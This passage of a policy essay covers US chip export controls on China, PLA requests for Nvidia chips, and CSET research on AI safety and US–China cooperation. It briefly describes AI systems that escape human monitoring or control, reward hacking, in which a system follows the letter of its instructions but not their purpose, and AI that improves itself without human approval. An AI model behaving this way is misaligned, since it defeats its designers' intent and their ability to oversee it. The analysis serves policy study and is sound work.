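On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences to export chips above set levels of computing power and data transfer speed to any buyer in China. It also restricted chipmaking equipment for China's advanced factories and barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. The chip rules were based on the chips' technical features, as CSET had advised, and the equipment rules followed the reasoning in Khan's papers.

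In other ways officials went beyond CSET's advice. They acted before allies had agreed, and the Netherlands and Japan only joined the equipment controls in 2023. To cover chips made in Taiwan without needing Taiwan's consent, Washington used a rule that extends American law to foreign goods made with American technology. It also planned to refuse most licences for Chinese companies. This came close to an embargo on the best AI chips, but China could still buy less powerful ones, so it was not the general embargo that CSET had warned against.

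CSET probably helped most by explaining the chip supply chain and training people who could write detailed rules about it. Its ideas could also reach the government through Khan and Ben Buchanan, who were on the White House staff. But it would be too strong to say that CSET directed the rules. The government had used performance limits for exports of powerful computers since the Cold War, so officials did not need a think tank to suggest them for chips, and CSET's published advice was more cautious than the policy.

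A weakness of feature-based controls is that companies can design products to fit them, as Nvidia soon did. It slowed the links between chips to make the A800, a version of the A100 that it could legally sell to China. The Commerce Department tightened the limits a year later, and the A800 is now banned too.

### The dispute over Nvidia's sales

By late 2025 the argument had moved from how to tighten the controls to whether to relax them. In *China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips*, published in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, Bresnick and McFaul (2025) warned that relaxing them would endanger national security. The same month, the Trump administration opened a way for Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to China, and in January 2026 it began considering licences case by case.

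*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which McFaul and Bresnick published in April 2026, two days before a House committee was due to discuss new chip bills, gives a fuller argument. It describes two ways American chips help the PLA. One is indirect, through the Chinese language models that PLA units ask for, such as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips and reportedly improved them by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of American models. One PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to control groups of unmanned vehicles, and another wanted one for cyberattack training.

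The other way is direct purchase. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. Baptista later found purchases and rentals by Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research and has been on the American export blacklist since 2001.

| Date | Buyer | Chips or computing time | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
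| July 2024 | PLA unit | 10 million core-hours, with Nvidia V100 or A100 chips available | Request | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | PLA research laboratory | Sixteen H100s | Request | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | Two seven-month rentals, each with eight-H200 servers | Award | Baptista |
| October 2026 | Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | Two H200s | Purchase | Baptista |

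Huang had said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and doesn't need them to build its forces. The PLA's requests for H100s cast doubt on the claim that it does not want them. His claim about dependence is stronger, since McFaul and Bresnick report that many of the PLA's documents require domestic technology. In the 2020 contracts, by contrast, CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. But requiring a domestic product does not guarantee a Huawei chip. Costello found that sellers often hid American processors inside servers described as Chinese.

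An Nvidia spokesman also said that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than appear in PLA records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. This is a good argument against the idea that the PLA is training its own leading models on these chips, but it is a weaker response to the actual requests, because running a finished model takes much less hardware. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, which can fit on two H100s.

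McFaul and Bresnick's indirect argument matters more for policy. If the PLA benefits whenever Chinese companies build better models, then almost any chip sold to a Chinese AI developer could help it, even if the developer never deals with the military. That reasoning supports the kind of broad restriction that CSET warned about in 2022. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that inaction "risks far graver consequences" than tighter limits, although they say at the start that they will not weigh the economic costs or the effect on China's efforts to make its own chips. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that more American computing power would help the PLA to some degree, and they say they cannot measure how much it uses.

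A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s per data centre or group of linked data centres. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned users.

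This closes much of a large gap, since Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in places such as Malaysia. It would do less to prevent the cases in the table. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its H200s from a little-known Chinese supplier and rented others from Chinese companies. The existing rules already prohibited most sales to the university, so stopping purchases like these depends on tracing the chips and punishing the sellers.

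Nvidia's position has also changed. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 12 November that Huang, the best-known advocate of selling to China, had resigned. Five days later his interim successor, Colette Kress, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. Stan reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the third quarter.

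Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Senate proposals would let Congress review chip licences, require the Commerce Department to track chips after they are sold, and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on selling machines to Chinese chipmakers. Khan had wanted those allies to restrict the same machines by agreement.

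## AI safety, caution and cooperation with China

Export controls may keep China behind in AI, but they don't make American systems reliable. Several CSET researchers treat unreliable AI as a security problem in its own right, and they think rivalry with China makes it worse. Their evidence comes from past accidents, invented scenarios, case studies and expert workshops rather than anything like the PLA contract records, so readers have to judge the reasoning for themselves.

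### How an AI accident could start a war

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes three ways AI systems fail. In a robustness failure, unfamiliar conditions cause a system to malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues a goal slightly different from the one its designers intended. In an assurance failure, people cannot properly monitor or control the system while it runs.

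One of their scenarios concerns a fictional American missile defence system called Global Eye. It scans sensor data for missile launches and, when it detects one with high confidence, fires interceptors without human approval. One day, odd atmospheric conditions cause a glare over the Bering Strait. Global Eye mistakes the glare for a series of launches and fires. Chinese radar picks up the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

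The original error is a robustness failure, which leads to disaster because the system acts too fast for anyone to stop it and a wary rival is watching. Arnold and Toner drew partly on a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be wrong. Global Eye leaves no time for anyone to make such a judgment. The scenario makes the danger easy to understand, but it doesn't show how likely such an accident is.

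Armed forces have the most reason to accept such risks when they fear falling behind. Arnold and Toner list competitive pressure among the conditions that make serious accidents more likely. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which did not use machine learning. Boeing rushed its development to compete with an Airbus aircraft, and two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people.

Imbrie and Kania had already applied this argument to the military in CSET's *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019). They feared that the United States, China and Russia would rush untested systems into service to gain an advantage, but also thought that bureaucracy and the difficulty of testing might slow them down. CSET's later studies of purchasing do not settle whether the PLA is rushing. Many of its requests set short deadlines, which look hasty, but the projects were probably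 experiments, and it is better for a system to fail in an experiment than in service.

### What to discuss with Beijing

Imbrie and Kania wanted the United States to work with its rivals on AI safety. In a 2020 Defense One article that CSET reprinted, they suggested starting with shared definitions, because Chinese discussions of AI safety also cover threats to social stability. Outside experts could then meet, sometimes with officials present, to discuss technical problems such as reward hacking, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but not their purpose. Later the countries could agree on ways to test AI systems, and eventually their armed forces could discuss testing directly.

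*AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)* (Gupta, 2020) describes further ideas from the full brief. Each country could translate the other's research to avoid misunderstandings. They could also compare how they weigh false alarms against missed threats, which matters a great deal for a system like Global Eye. Another proposal draws on the Open Skies treaty, which let its members conduct unarmed observation flights over one another's territory.

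Imbrie and Kania's boldest suggestion was to share some safety technology, as the United States offered to do during the Cold War with permissive action links, the coded locks it had developed to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They thought American, Chinese and Russian experts could explore similar failsafes for AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the same precedent to argue that a country may be safer if its competitors are safer too.

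Imbrie and Kania acknowledge that help with reliability could let a rival field better weapons sooner. The nuclear locks were an unusually easy case, since a lock does not make a missile more accurate. A method that helps a drone recognise objects in fog might stop it from attacking a school bus, but would also help it hit a tank. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) weighs the risks of cooperation topic by topic and favours research on verification, meaning ways to check what another party is doing with AI. Such research seems closer to the nuclear locks than general reliability work does.

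China has a growing number of researchers who could cooperate on AI safety. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory counts an English-language article on AI safety towards a country's total if at least one author is at an organisation there. For 2019 to 2024 it found 11,829 American articles, or 21% of the world total, and 6,772 Chinese ones, or 12%. Annual output grew by 66% in the United States and 365% in China.

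China still devotes a smaller share of its AI research to safety than the United States does. Dividing these figures by the Observatory's counts of all AI papers gives about 1.5% for China and 4.5% for the United States. The shares also imply a world total of roughly 56,000 articles, so the category must include much more than research on losing control of advanced AI. The count omits Chinese-language work and does not show whether developers in either country use the research.

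### Costly signals

Talks are of limited use if neither side believes the other's promises. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, addresses this problem with an idea from the study of international relations, the costly signal, and describes four types. A costly signal is a statement or action that others have more reason to believe because the sender will lose money, reputation or political support if it doesn't follow through.

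| Type of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | Promising publicly to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, as it keeps the commitment | Accounting for how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may recover them | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

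The most convincing signals often reveal secrets, which makes them difficult for governments to send. China would learn more from watching the Pentagon test an AI weapon than from reading a statement that the test took place, but the Pentagon has good reasons not to allow that. Signals can also have unwanted effects. The authors point out that American talk of "democratic AI" may alienate partners who do not share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy.

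The paper's best-known example involved OpenAI and Anthropic. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its competitors hurried to respond, but Anthropic held back its own chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similarly capable. The paper classed this as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up potential business for as long as it waited. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper said the excitement over ChatGPT might have started a "race to the bottom" on safety.

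A weakness of the comparison is that outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic was being cautious or wasn't ready, and that the signal lasted only until Claude went on sale.

Toner had been on OpenAI's board since 2021, according to Fortune (2024). Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in The New York Times in November 2023 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reprimanded her for the paper. In an email to colleagues, Altman called it dangerous to the company, especially while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. Senior OpenAI leaders discussed removing her, but within weeks the board dismissed Altman instead, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned in less than five days, and Toner left the board.

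### The workshop on AI that builds AI

In July 2025 CSET held a closed day-and-a-half workshop on using AI to do AI research, with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the discussions. Its co-authors include Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress, and Saif Khan, who argued for controls on chipmaking machines in earlier CSET papers. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread more slowly, also took part.

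The participants agreed that AI companies already use their best models to help build new ones, often before releasing them. They also broadly agreed that automation could dramatically accelerate progress and that governments should prepare now. If AI did most of the research, people would understand less of it and have less time to react to the results.

They disagreed about how likely this was. Toner and colleagues describe four possible paths:

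- Automation speeds up research, which leads to better AI and still more automation, until progress becomes explosive.
- Automation spreads, but each improvement becomes harder to find and progress levels off.
- AI speeds up some tasks while others, such as planning new research programmes, remain slow and hold everything back.
- Human researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so they remain central even if progress is fast.

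To illustrate the third path, suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at the old speed. A project that used to take 100 days would take 28, which is less than four times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would take 20 days.

Participants also disagreed about how quickly an AI that could do AI research would become capable in other fields. Some thought it would soon be good at almost anything. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow physical experiments, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing. That delay could give governments time to respond.

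More evidence might not settle these arguments, because each side can explain away results it did not expect. At the time of the workshop, models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer.

The participants still wanted much better data. They asked for tests of whether AI can complete long, messy tasks and learn new skills as it works. They also wanted companies to share how much research their staff delegate to AI, how quickly training methods are improving, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. They disagreed about whether disclosure should be compulsory. Some with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally with agencies. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal requirements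 could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what they share.

A workshop can show what informed people believe and where they disagree, but it does not measure anything. One researcher at the workshop said that AI could do some well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. His experience does not show the average gain, and Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down. To measure the effect, researchers would have to time comparable tasks with and without AI, or record the same indicators at several companies over time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes such indicators, including how researchers divide their time and how much companies spend on computing compared with staff.

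Concern has grown since the workshop. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies said in a letter that full automation of AI research was close, and asked the US government to develop the ability to "pace" it through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found empirical support for the claim of rapid progress. The letter itself is still testimony, though its signatories have information that outsiders lack.

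### How far behind is China?

CSET's researchers do not all give the same answer. In "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay, Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that Americans were overestimating Chinese language models, because Chinese developers depended heavily on foreign research and chips and had to satisfy their own government's censors. They concluded that the United States could regulate AI without giving China the lead.

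The essay's account of China is out of date. By January 2025, RAND was describing China as a developer of some of the world's most advanced AI systems. But comparisons of public models may understate the American lead, because American companies often use new models internally before releasing them.

The essay's conclusion about regulation has held up better. Congress passed no law regulating the most advanced models during those years, so federal regulation cannot explain why the gap narrowed. But the conclusion is harder to apply now that the gap is smaller. A rule that delayed American developers by six months would leave the United States ahead if its lead were two years, but would put China in front if the lead were only three months, unless China slowed down too.

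William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang warn that China is pursuing several routes to general AI, including research modelled on the brain, while American companies concentrate on large language models. If they are right, a comparison of chatbots could miss the most important Chinese work. However, pursuing several routes does not guarantee that any will succeed, and China's strongest results so far have come from the same kind of models that American companies build.

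Distillation is one reason a lead may not last, because it lets a Chinese company gain some of the benefit of expensive American research without repeating it. Toner discussed distillation in testimony to a Senate committee in April 2026. Chip controls do not directly prevent distillation, though the company still needs chips to train and run its own model.

China can also gain influence without having the best model. In CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2026), Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen argue that it hopes to do so by spreading its technology abroad. They want the United States to support American open models, encourage permissive licences and recalibrate its export controls. Supporting open models is in tension with protecting a lead, since anyone, including the PLA, can download them.

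### Can the United States compete and be careful?

People who favour both chip controls and AI safety can argue that the controls allow more time for caution. For this to work, the controls must preserve an American lead, Americans must use some of that lead to make AI safer, and rivalry with China must not rule out talks.

There is good evidence that chip controls help preserve the US lead in computing power, since the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission largely blames them for China's shortage. Toner and colleagues think this lead would matter more if AI research were automated, because a company with more chips could run more automated researchers at once. They suggest that controls on computing power could then slow competitors. The US lead in models has been harder to keep. Chinese developers have narrowed it despite four years of chip controls, although it might have disappeared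 without them.

The argument that Americans will use their lead to improve safety is much weaker. Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude shows that a company can hold back, but only briefly and to its own disadvantage. Toner and colleagues expect competition to drive developers to automate their research as fast as they can, even if the developers dislike the consequences. A lead over China does little to relieve that pressure, because OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other. The government could slow all American companies together, but so far it has not chosen to.

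Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive and a CSET donor, opposed a proposed six-month pause in AI development in 2023 because he thought it would benefit China. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". One reply, based on Arnold and Toner's work, is that haste can also make a country lose its advantage, as it did Boeing. Their proposals, such as reporting accidents and paying for safety research, would also slow developers far less than a pause. Schmidt's and Vance's objections are stronger against long delays that bind only American companies. The AI company employees who wrote in July 2026 seem to have recognised this, since they asked for international coordination.

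Other critics believe that talk of a race helps create one. If American leaders think China is about to overtake them, they may cut back on testing, and Chinese leaders who see this may do the same. Heather Roff argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2019 that the AI "arms race" was not really an arms race. Some of CSET's own people shared this concern. Remco Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding warned against zero-sum thinking about China in a 2018 Foreign Affairs essay, shortly before CSET opened, and Imbrie and Kania wrote that the idea of an arms race could make the problem worse.

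CSET usually responds to exaggerated fears with better evidence. The 2023 essay, for example, cited China's weaknesses to argue that the United States had time to regulate. This response works best when China is far behind. Now that the gap is smaller, accurate figures may encourage haste more than they discourage it. CSET itself also uses the language of winning, as in the title of its 2025 symposium.

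Rivalry has not ended contact between the United States and China. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that American and Soviet leaders signed arms control agreements while competing for nuclear superiority. According to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, which continued after chip controls were introduced. Scientists from several countries, including China, have called for a ban on AI that improves itself without human approval, though *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that nobody has settled what meaningful approval would involve. American and Chinese officials also planned a dialogue on AI for September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China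 Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

Getting results from such meetings is harder. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists disagreements over values and the role of the United Nations, as well as growing commercial rivalry. Toner told ChinaTalk that the two countries do not agree on what the problem is. At one discussion she attended, even the Chinese organisers disagreed over whether to focus on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

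ChinaTalk also published a survey in which experts rated twelve possible topics for US-China talks on AI safety. The experts generally thought the topics were valuable, but the specialists in US-China relations gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks. One was nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already reached an agreement under President Biden. The other was using new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software. Neither would require the United States or China to slow its development of AI.
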